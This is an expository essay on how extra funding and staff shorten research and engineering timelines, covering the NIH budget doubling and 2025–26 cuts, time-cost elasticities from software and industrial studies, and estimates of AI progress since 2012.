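Freeman and Van Reenen add that biology and medicine did not increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005, although they received a larger share of basic research funding. They concede that nobody knows how many papers would have appeared without the doubling, or whether the papers got better. They say most scientists believe the doubling sped up discovery.

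Much of the money went into larger grants. The average new R01, the main type of grant, rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $345,000 in 2003, or 59 percent before adjusting for inflation, while the number of new grants rose by 30 percent. A laboratory with a larger grant may run a bigger experiment and still publish one paper about it, so counting papers could miss some of the benefit.

### When the money stopped growing

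The doubling increased the number of people in research more clearly than the number of papers. Graduate students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate and a temporary job) do most of the experiments in biomedical laboratories. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18 percent during the doubling. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of the foreign-born had also earned their doctorates abroad. Losses in other countries therefore probably offset some of the growth in American research.

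Universities hired many young researchers on "soft money", meaning salaries that depend on grants, as Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, describes. When the budget stopped growing, more scientists were competing for fewer new grants. Freeman and Van Reenen give these figures for R01s and similar grants:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from first-time applicants | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
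| Their success rate | 22.7 percent | 20.5 percent | 14.7 percent |
| Applications from previously funded scientists | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Their success rate | 35.0 percent | 35.1 percent | 23.6 percent |
| Grants awarded to both groups | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |

In 2006 the NIH awarded fewer of these grants than before the doubling, although its budget still bought roughly 50% more research than in 1998. The grants were larger, and because a grant usually runs for several years, the NIH had already promised much of its 2006 budget to existing projects.

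Scientists responded by applying more often. About half of the new projects that won grants in 2003 did so at the first attempt, but 28 percent did in 2007. Revising and resubmitting an application could delay a project by perhaps a year, so the slowdown probably undid some of the time savings from the surge. The NIH also cut the number of senior researchers running its own laboratories by 9 percent.

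### Why growing quickly costs more

Freeman and Van Reenen attribute much of this to adjustment costs, the extra expense and disruption of expanding quickly. New laboratories need equipment and staff, and experienced scientists lose research time training newcomers, as Brooks's programmers did. Opening five laboratories at once is likely to cause more than five times as much disruption as opening one.

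Economists often describe this with a quadratic cost curve. If opening n laboratories in a year has an adjustment cost of c × n², then opening N laboratories in equal numbers over k years costs

k × c × (N/k)² = c × N²/k

Doubling in one year therefore has five times the adjustment cost of doubling in five. Suppose a sponsor has 100 laboratories and wants 200. Each costs $1 million a year to run, and c is $10,000:

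| | Doubling in one year | Doubling in five years |
|---|---|---|
| New laboratories per year | 100 | 20 |
| Total adjustment cost | $100 million | $20 million |
| Extra laboratory-years of work in the first five years | 500 | 300 |

The fast expansion yields 200 more laboratory-years of work by the end of the fifth year. The extra $80 million in adjustment costs raises the cost of each additional laboratory-year from $1 million to $1.4 million. A sponsor with no deadline should expand gradually, but one who badly needs the result soon might be willing to pay 40 percent more.

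Freeman and Van Reenen recommend gradual growth partly because their model gives no special value to early results, beyond ordinary discounting of future benefits. They cite studies showing that adjustment costs in research are substantial, but they assume the shape of the cost curve rather than measuring it for the NIH. They accept that a sudden expansion would be better if most of the cost were fixed and irreversible, but they doubt that this is true of research as a whole.

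Rapid growth also creates a problem for young researchers, even if nobody cuts the budget afterward. Suppose 5 percent of researchers leave each year. A field of 100 people must hire 5 a year to stay the same size. To double over five years by adding 20 people a year, it must hire 25 in the first year and 29 in the fifth. Once it stops growing at 200, it needs only 10 a year. If it doubles in one year instead, hiring falls from 105 to 10 the next year. Students who enter during the boom can finish their training just as most of the openings disappear.

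### The returns to NIH grants

Defenders of the doubling can reply that Sachs stopped counting too soon. He argued that the NIH must expect results within a few years because its grants last only three to five, which is reasonable for papers but not for drugs. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) traced NIH grants to the papers they supported and then to patents citing those papers. Only 20 percent of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had led to research cited in a patent within ten years. Even after 20 years, fewer than 5 percent of NIH grants had led to research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

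The study tested whether the money caused the patents by using a quirk in how the NIH chooses grants. Expert committees rank applications within each scientific field. Each institute then funds applications from several fields in order of rank until its money runs out. Whether an application near the cutoff gets funded therefore depends partly on how the rankings from different fields happen to combine.

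Suppose two areas of cancer research each have five applications near the cutoff, each for $2 million. On average, each area would get $5 million. If one wins three grants and the other two, the first has a $1 million windfall and the second a $1 million shortfall. Azoulay and colleagues compared such windfalls with later patents by companies, after adjusting for the applications' scores.

They estimated that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or 2.3 if they counted only patents citing NIH-funded work. The larger figure includes related patents that don't cite such work, so it accounts for any private research that public money displaced. It is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to more than five. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a study of one disease would miss much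 of the benefit.

In a 2025 article in *Science*, Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked which drugs had links to research that a smaller NIH would not have funded. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* explains that they used the NIH's own priority rankings to identify the grants from 1980 to 2007 that a 40 percent smaller budget would have excluded. They then looked for these "at-risk" grants behind 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) gives the counts:

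| Link to NIH research | Number of drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A patent cites any NIH-funded research | 331 | 59 percent |
| A patent cites research from an at-risk grant | 286 | 51 percent |
| At least a quarter of the research cited is from at-risk grants | 65 | 12 percent |
| A patent directly acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3 percent |

The 51 percent figure attracted the most attention, but it is a poor measure of how many drugs needed the at-risk grants. If 40 percent of NIH-funded papers came from such grants, a drug whose patents cited four NIH-funded papers at random would have an 87 percent chance of citing at least one from an at-risk grant. The 12 percent figure is more informative, though it is still not a count of drugs that would never have existed without the grants. The study leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and medical devices, so the NIH's total contribution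 could be much larger. Clancy adds in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that the team found no evidence that the at-risk grants linked to drugs were of lower quality.

These studies are strong evidence that NIH money isn't generally wasted, but they don't measure the return on a sudden surge. The windfalls that Azoulay and colleagues studied funded projects scientists had already proposed, often in laboratories that were ready to start. An extra $13 billion a year can push up salaries or force universities to build laboratories, which an extra million dollars for one field doesn't do. The drug study compares two budgets that differ for 27 years, long enough for universities and scientists to adjust.

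Neither study measures how much sooner a discovery arrived. A drug that relied on an at-risk grant might have come two or twenty years later without it. Sampat, who helped write both studies, still calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best", which is consistent with believing that NIH research is valuable but that Congress expanded it badly.

### Moving scientists to a new topic

During the doubling, scientists could mostly continue with the topics they already knew. A crash program has to persuade many of them to work on its goal instead. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated the cost of getting scientists to change topics by studying how they responded when the NIH invited applications on particular topics. He used grant data from 2002 to 2009 and compared the wording of each invitation with that of the scientists' earlier papers.

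Getting scientists to change direction even slightly was expensive. According to the abstract of a 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, a fairly small change of topic, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Scientists cared much more about whether the topic resembled their own work than about the size of the grant. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

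This suggests that the first recruits to a crash program are cheap, because they already work on something close to its goal, and that each further expansion must attract people from more distant fields. Paying scientists to move may still be worthwhile, since Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the extra cost. Scientists also move for reasons other than money. Many of the researchers who started COVID-19 trials in 2020 probably switched because of the emergency.

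### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's recent cuts offer a chance to study the reverse of the doubling, a sudden loss of funding. Its 2026 budget proposal would have cut NIH funding from roughly $48 billion to about $27 billion, according to ITIF's *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). By September 2025, Congress was leaning toward keeping the budget nearly level, according to Ars Technica's *Study* (2025), and the National Cancer Institute's 2026 budget was close to its 2023 level.

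By May 2025, the administration had already canceled more than 2,100 NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion, according to reports cited by ITIF. The Brennan Center counts over $3 billion in grants cut or frozen that year at the NIH and the National Science Foundation combined. Its lower figure may leave out money that scientists had already spent or grants that the agencies later restored.

The NIH has also lost staff. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (2026), given to a House committee, reported that 1,112 PhD-trained workers had left the agency and that 13 of its 27 institutes and centers had no permanent scientific leader.

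These figures measure lost money and people, not lost discoveries. Cutler and Glaeser (2025), in *Cutting the NIH*, estimated that the proposed cuts would cost society 16 times what they saved, but that is a forecast, and Congress seemed likely to approve smaller cuts. Many of the canceled projects would not have produced their main results by now, and any drugs based on those results would have been many years away.

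The effects on staffing may last longer than the cuts. Ginexi argues that restoring a budget does not bring back the expertise of researchers who have left. If she is right, a cut followed by an equal increase would leave the NIH with less research capacity than a steady budget, and rebuilding that capacity quickly would bring the same adjustment costs as the doubling.

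## Estimates of how much more effort shortens the time

Unlike the NIH, industrial and software projects have finishing dates, and economists and engineers have studied how much it costs to bring them forward. Most of their figures give the extra cost of saving time, so comparing them with the elasticities for Apollo or with estimates for whole fields of research requires converting them first.

### Turning extra cost into an elasticity

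If calendar time T is proportional to R^(−e), where R is the effort rate, then R is proportional to T^(−1/e). Total cost C is the effort rate multiplied by the time, so

C = R × T, which is proportional to T^(1 − 1/e)

Let x be the percentage by which total cost rises when a sponsor shortens a project by 1 percent. The exponent on T is then −x, which gives

x = 1/e − 1, or e = 1/(1 + x)

If saving 1 percent of the time adds 1 percent to the cost, e is 0.5. If it adds 4 percent, e is 0.2, and if it adds nothing, e is 1. A project that gets cheaper as it speeds up has a negative x and an elasticity above 1. The formula makes no sense when x is below −1, because the faster project costs less per month as well as less in total, so its sponsor isn't paying more to finish sooner.

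### New products, foreign factories and oil projects

Economists had long assumed that haste costs money, but Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) noted in *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process* that, outside a few areas, little or no information existed on how much sooner companies could bring a new product to market by spending more. They estimated this trade-off between time and cost for 29 product innovations. In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, they studied what makes haste more expensive on some projects than on others, and compared how long each project took with the length that would have earned the most profit.

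That comparison relied on managers' estimates of what a particular product would have cost at another pace. Asking managers is sensible because nobody runs the same project twice. But managers have seen only the pace they chose, so their guesses about a much faster pace may be poor.

Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, made similar estimates for 20 projects in which companies built factories abroad using American technology. Faster projects cost more, so their elasticities of time were below 1. Haste added more to the cost when the technology had not yet been used commercially, when the project was large, and when a larger firm ran it. Crash programs are usually very large and use new technology. If Teece's pattern holds beyond factories, their sponsors will probably save less time for their money than ordinary manufacturers would.

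Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, found the opposite in a study of 459 oil and gas investment projects around the world from 1997 to 2010. On average, finishing a month sooner would have cut the cost of a project by $6.3 million. Finishing sooner would have lowered the cost of about 88 percent of the projects and raised the cost of the rest. This agrees with General Schriever's claim that the fastest way to develop a weapon is also the cheapest.

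The most likely explanation is that ordinary projects contain a lot of slack. Equipment sits idle and permits arrive late while the firm keeps paying overhead. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that firms were better at speeding up cheaply if they were large, had experienced managers, invested more in research, or worked in richer and more stable countries. This is compatible with Teece's finding that haste costs large firms more, because a firm that has already removed its slack has to pay for any further speed.

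Oil companies know how to build what they are building, so these results are weak evidence about research. But they suggest that a sponsor may be able to save the first few months at no extra cost. NASA's 1962 budget forecasts for Apollo implied the same.

### How much software schedules can shrink

Software managers have better data, because companies have recorded the size, staffing and duration of thousands of projects. They use these records to build cost models, formulas that predict how much effort a new system will take. One of the best known is COCOMO, developed at the University of Southern California. It estimates effort from the amount of code, then adjusts for factors such as the team's experience and how tight the schedule is.

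Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, give the penalties for tight schedules in the 1981 version and in COCOMO II, whose developers fitted the 2000 release to 161 industry projects. The elasticities follow from the conversion formula:

| Cut in schedule | Extra effort, 1981 version | Elasticity | Extra effort, COCOMO II | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
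| 15 percent | 8 percent | 0.68 | 14 percent | 0.55 |
| 25 percent | 23 percent | 0.58 | 43 percent | 0.45 |

The elasticity falls as the schedule tightens. In COCOMO II, it is only 0.36 when the schedule cut goes from 15 to 25 percent. According to *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort in COCOMO II Model*, COCOMO II does not accept cuts of more than 25 percent. A team making that cut spends effort at 1.9 times the normal rate, so the model can't estimate the effect of tripling the staff.

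Yang and colleagues suspected that even the higher penalties were too low. They compared the effort that projects used with what the model predicted when they left out the schedule. Projects that reported the tightest schedules used 94 percent more effort than predicted in one version of the database and 62 percent more in another. If those projects cut their schedules by 25 percent, their elasticities were about 0.30 and 0.37. But only about a dozen projects in each version reported such tight schedules.

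The projects' reports of schedule compression were also unreliable. Yang and colleagues calculated each schedule's compression by comparing it with the model's estimate of a normal schedule, and the result matched the project's own rating in only 26 of 161 cases. Of the 99 projects that reported a normal schedule, 19 had finished in less than 77 percent of the time the model estimated as normal. Either many teams hurried without knowing it, or the model estimates normal schedules poorly.

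Other commercial models give different results even for small changes in schedule. PRICE-S adds no cost for a schedule within about 10 percent of normal, while SEER-SEM rules out any schedule shorter than the one it calculates. For a team that wants to finish 5 percent sooner, the elasticity is 1 in PRICE-S and 0 in SEER-SEM.

### Putnam's fourth-power rule

Lawrence Putnam, who founded QSM, proposed a much steeper penalty. He based it on projects from the US Army's computer commands, and QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* gives his equation:

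Size = process productivity × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

For a system of a given size and a team of given productivity, effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3) is constant. Its cube, effort × time⁴, is therefore constant too, so total effort rises as the fourth power of the compression. In the conversion formula, x is 4 and e is 0.2. Doubling the staff multiplies the time by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, a saving of 13 percent.

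The rule applies only within a narrow range. Another column in QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* defines a minimum time that no comparable project among 4,000 had beaten, and says there is little to gain from taking more than 30 percent longer than that. Going from the slow end of this range to the fast end saves 23 percent of the time, but multiplies total effort by 2.9 and effort per unit of time by 3.7. One observer applied the rule to a 40 percent cut in time and found that it would take 7.7 times the effort. QSM agreed that this was unrealistic, because nobody could finish that fast with any amount of effort.

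The evidence for an exponent of four is weak. In 1984 QSM compared projects of similar size and productivity and got an exponent of about 4.2, but from only 23 projects. A larger comparison gave 3.6. Samuel Conte and his co-authors then pointed out that QSM had used the fourth-power rule to calculate each project's productivity, so the study was bound to give an exponent near four. Putnam agreed that the result was circular.

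QSM tried again without the circularity by sorting projects by team size. For projects of 100,000 lines of code, teams of 20 or more people took an average of 8.9 months and 178 person-months, while teams of five or fewer took 9.1 months and 24.5 person-months. Taken at face value, these figures imply an exponent of about 90 and an elasticity of about 0.01. QSM concluded that the trade-off is large and still believed that the exponent lies between 3 and 5, but admitted that this comparison couldn't show where in that range. QSM's *Haste Makes Waste When You Over-Staff to Achieve Schedule Compression* attributes the tiny saving in time to defects, because the large teams created over five times as many and then had to find and fix them.

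A newer example, *The Laws of Software Staffing* (Beckett 2013), modeled a project that took 8.1 months and 44 person-months, and found that finishing in 7.3 months would take 62 person-months. That implies an elasticity of about 0.23, close to Putnam's. But Beckett also works with QSM's models, so this result isn't independent evidence for Putnam's estimate.

Equations fitted to other data are quite different from Putnam's rule. Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross (2009) give three in *Approaches to Calculating Systems Engineering Schedule in Parametric Cost Models*. In the first, effort rises as the 0.88 power of the compression, an elasticity of 0.53. In the second, the power is only 0.085, an elasticity of 0.92. In the third, projects that took longer also used more effort, and Gaffney et al. conclude that time and effort cannot be traded for each other. Putnam's rule is therefore best read as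 a warning that saving the last few weeks can be extremely expensive, since its estimate of the elasticity could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

### An equation for whole fields of research

A software team knows roughly how much code it has to write. Researchers usually don't know how much work a discovery will take, so economists estimate how the pace of a whole field depends on the number of people in it. They mostly use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

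dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, such as the yield of a crop or the efficiency of a chess program, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The parallel-returns exponent λ measures how much research output rises with the number of people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because some of them repeat each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".

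The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries help researchers make further ones, and negative if those discoveries have used up the easy ideas.

To find how long a field takes to reach a goal, suppose the number of researchers stays constant. Moving everything that contains A to one side and adding up the progress from the starting level A₀ to the goal A₁ gives

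∫ A^(−φ) dA = δ L^λ T

The left side depends on the starting level, the goal and φ, but not on the number of researchers. If L rises, T must fall just enough to keep the right side the same, so T is proportional to L^(−λ). The elasticity of time is therefore λ.

The fraction of time saved does not depend on φ. If ideas get harder to find, a goal that would have taken 20 years might take 60, but with λ at 0.5, doubling the researchers from the start saves 29 percent of the time in either case. A surge that begins halfway through can shorten only the time that remains.

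### What economists have found for λ

Published estimates of λ are mostly low but vary widely. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found an average of around 0.2, the same as Putnam's elasticity for software. They also found some sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer certain results. Estimates were higher in studies that measured research by the number of workers and lower in those that covered only rich countries. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from about 0.1 to 0.85. Doubling the number of researchers would shorten the time by 7 percent at the bottom of that range and 45 percent at the top.

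The low figures probably understate what extra researchers can do. If economists measure research effort badly, the pace of progress will seem to depend on it less than it really does. Changes in patent law, for example, can change the number of patents even if the underlying work stays the same. Spending figures have a similar problem, because when a budget doubles, some of the extra money goes to higher salaries. Results also take time to appear, as the NIH's grants show, so a study that compares this year's researchers with this year's patents will miss some of the effect.

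Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey from the research group Epoch AI, report a more basic difficulty. Often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that λ is 0, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. Erdil and his coauthors don't conclude that researchers are useless, because the data are too poor to show how useful they are.

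A single idea can contribute more than years of routine work, as computer chess shows. Between 2013 and 2024, programmers steadily improved Stockfish, a free chess program, so that it needed less computing to play equally well. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when they added neural networks, an idea partly borrowed from outside the project. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the number of programmers working on Stockfish.

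Economists also have to decide whom to count. For chess programs, they could count only the people building the best ones or everyone who works on game-playing software. Suppose the narrow group grows tenfold while the broad one doubles, and the programs become four times as efficient. A common rough method divides the growth in output by the growth in inputs, both measured on a logarithmic scale. It gives a return to research of 0.6 with the narrow count and 2 with the broad one.

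Economists write that return as r = λ/β, where β is 1 − φ. It is the long-run growth of technology for each percent of growth in research, and is easily confused with λ. An r of 1.25 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8, or from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32. In the first case, ten times as many researchers would reach a fixed goal in a tenth of the time. In the second, they would need 40 percent of the time. Economists can estimate r fairly well from long records of steady growth, but a crash program's sponsor needs to know λ, which those records may not reveal.

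### Estimates for AI research

Most work on AI research has this limitation. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, takes its r of 1.25 for software from earlier research by Erdil and colleagues, then uses a λ of 0.4 to calculate the other exponent. With that λ, doubling the research effort would save 24 percent of the time. But the model uses a λ of 0.14 to set the overall pace of software progress, and with that value doubling the effort would save only 9 percent. Neither value of λ is based on observations of an AI company expanding.

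*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several inputs that could hold AI research back even if companies hired many more people. The most important for a crash program is probably computing power for experiments. If it doesn't grow with the staff, new researchers will spend more of their time waiting for it.

An elasticity for people can therefore be much lower than an elasticity for money. Suppose the pace of research is proportional to L^0.4 × E^0.4, where L is the number of staff and E is the computing power for experiments. Doubling the staff alone shortens the time by 24 percent, but doubling both shortens it by 43 percent. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data and computing power, which would help show how much each contributes.

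AI can also do some of the research itself, so better AI speeds up the search for still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback would accelerate progress, even without more staff or computing power, if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports, the gain per point appears to have been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. In the research equation, this feedback works like a higher φ. It brings the goal closer, but as long as the exponents stay constant, extra human researchers still shorten the remaining time by the same percentage.

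A thought experiment from 2025 illustrates the different effects of having more researchers and having faster ones. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company like today's leading AI laboratories and a slower rival. The rival has the same total computing power, but a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and none of the strongest researchers. They argue that anyone who expects the rival to make much less progress should also expect a company with a huge staff of very fast AI researchers to make much more than today's laboratories. Expecting the rival to do about as well would mean believing that progress depends almost entirely on computing power.

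With a λ of 0.4, a fifth of the staff takes only 1.9 times as long to do the same work, so having less time hurts the rival far more than having fewer people. Making every researcher 50 times as fast would speed up the work 50-fold if experiments kept up, while hiring 50 times as many researchers would speed it up only 4.8-fold. Until AI agents could do research, a crash program could hire more people but could not make them all think faster.

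The argument assumes that speeding up researchers would help about as much as slowing them down would hurt, which may not be true. Laboratories have organized their work around the present ratio of people to computer chips. Departing from that ratio would hurt the rival, but it wouldn't help a company with fast AI researchers. Defenders can reply that AI research has continued through a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012, so it can't depend heavily on a particular ratio. But the largest models have grown as well, and the number of experiments that a laboratory can run at close to full size may have increased much less. The thought experiment can help show what someone believes about these bottlenecks, but it can't supply a value for λ.

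### Why the estimates disagree

On one scale, the estimates run from almost zero to above 1:

| Source | What it covers | Elasticity | Time saved by doubling the effort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida | Oil and gas projects | Above 1 for most, where the formula applies | More than 50 percent |
| NASA's 1962 forecasts | Landing on the Moon a year sooner | 0.66 | 37 percent |
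| Gaffney and colleagues | Two equations in which effort buys time | 0.53 and 0.92 | 31 and 47 percent |
| COCOMO II | Software, 15 percent sooner | 0.55 | 32 percent |
| COCOMO II | Software, from 15 to 25 percent sooner | 0.36 | 22 percent |
| Putnam's rule | Software | 0.2 | 13 percent |
| QSM | Large software teams against small ones | 0.01 | 1 percent |
| Sequeira and Neves | Research in general | About 0.2 | 13 percent |
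| *GATE* | AI software research, main assumption | 0.4 | 24 percent |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing plans with finished projects. A planner rightly compares two schedules for the same project, but usually assumes that nothing goes wrong on the faster one. Records of finished projects include everything that went wrong, but estimates based on them involve comparing different projects. Suppose an easy system takes five people 10 months and a hard one takes ten people 12 months. From these two projects alone, doubling the staff seems to make a project take a fifth longer. But if five people would have needed 18 months for the hard system, doubling the staff saved a third of the time, an elasticity of 0.58. QSM's 0.01 is almost certainly too low for this reason.

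Problems missing from the data can also make speed look cheaper than it is. A leaking pipeline or a bankrupt contractor makes an oil project both late and expensive. Projects that avoid such problems finish sooner and cost less, so it looks as if speed saved money. This may explain some of the savings in the oil study, though the slack is probably real.

Discovery probably has a lower elasticity than engineering, as Teece's results for new technology suggest. The low average for λ seems consistent with this, but poor measurement could produce much of the gap. National figures also cover researchers working on thousands of unrelated questions. A crash program could do better than those figures if it funds many independent approaches to one question, as Scherer's model shows, or worse if it has to wait for a single missing idea.

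Almost all of these figures describe small changes. The software models cover increases in the effort rate of up to about fourfold, whereas Apollo's workforce grew almost ninefold in five years. The research equation sets no limit on how much more effort can shorten a project, but only because it contains no serial steps. With a λ of 0.4, it implies that a thousand times as many researchers would finish a 20-year project in 15 months, even if the project included an experiment that takes two years.

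## Whether the investment surge after 2012 sped up AI

AI research has grown far more than most of the projects and fields behind those estimates. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week, and it won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Technology companies then began paying for larger networks, more chips and more researchers. No single sponsor set the goal, and the spending has not yet fallen, so the surge is a crash program only in a loose sense.

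If more money and manpower shorten the work, AI should have improved faster as both grew, though less than proportionally. If progress is limited by steps that must be done in sequence, extra spending should have made little difference, because a large training run takes months and researchers must finish one before they can learn from it. If progress depends mainly on the state of knowledge, it should have come in bursts after particular discoveries, and heavy spending between them should have achieved little.

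A steady rate of improvement would fit more than one of these views. If ideas get harder to find about as fast as the number of researchers grows, the rate would stay steady even though every researcher contributes. Changes in the rate are therefore more informative than its average.

### What companies put in

Money, people and computing power grew at very different rates:

| Input | Growth | Growth per year |
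|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment in AI | About 13-fold from 2014 to 2024 | 29 percent |
| AI publications | 2.5-fold from 2013 to 2024 | 9 percent |
| Computing power for AI research | More than ten-million-fold since 2012 | More than threefold |
| World's AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |

The figures for investment, publications and the world's computing capacity come from Stanford HAI. Investment reached about $252 billion in 2024, but that includes takeovers. Publications are a rough substitute for the number of researchers, since leading companies keep much of their work secret. Still, their growth is close to Davidson's assumption of 11 percent more researchers a year.

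The new money therefore went much more to chips than to people. The price of a given amount of computation also fell, so computing power grew faster than spending. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Needing less computing for the same result

Researchers often measure progress in AI methods by how much less computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests. Most tests are useful only briefly, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Ho and colleagues joined the tests into one scale by assuming that

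score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

They then assumed that capability depends on the number of operations used in training, F, and the quality of the methods, b:

C = k ln F + b

Meta trained each family of its LLaMA models in several sizes with the same methods, so differences within a family show what computing alone adds. This gave a k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

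exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Leading models improved by 0.55 points a year in total. On these figures, slightly more than half of that would have come without larger training runs.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain could be from 1-fold (no gain) to 50-fold, depending on which LLaMA family k is taken from. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with a range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16- to 60-fold by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

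These gains may not have come from a steady stream of new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, an older kind of language network, with the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Gundlach's team extrapolated to the largest models and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, most of it from the switch to the Transformer. The total is shaky because the extrapolation spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing, but the pattern is plausible.

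If they are right, the Transformer was worth much less to anyone who could afford only small models, and a huge budget would have achieved much less without the Transformer. That means there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the discovery and the money.

Better data also helped. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing needed 12-fold, and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering of text may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of new designs may have been to make huge training runs possible. Still, many people or machines can share the work of filtering text and testing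 the results, so the finding somewhat supports the view that more effort speeds up progress.

### A faster pace since 2024

Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' rate of improvement nearly doubled after April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. Their method often detects accelerations in simulated data that contain none. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found an acceleration in three of four measures.

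The acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Companies train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. These models improved two to three times as fast as others, mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of programming tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

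The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's pace was roughly constant before and after. Spending grew throughout this period, so if it had caused the acceleration, both companies should have sped up gradually. A sudden doubling looks more like the result of a discovery. Anthropic probably sped up later because it began large-scale reinforcement learning later, though it may have needed more chips to do so.

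### Pretraining loss in 2026

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. All the models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes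 Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That improvement would take almost seven years at the old rate and one year at the new rate.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Judged by loss alone, soaring investment in those years produced almost no progress. But loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

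The index also shows a much smaller change in 2026, when it hardly sped up even though loss was falling seven times as fast. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from 147 in April 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, or about 13 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by mid-September, which is about 14 points a year.

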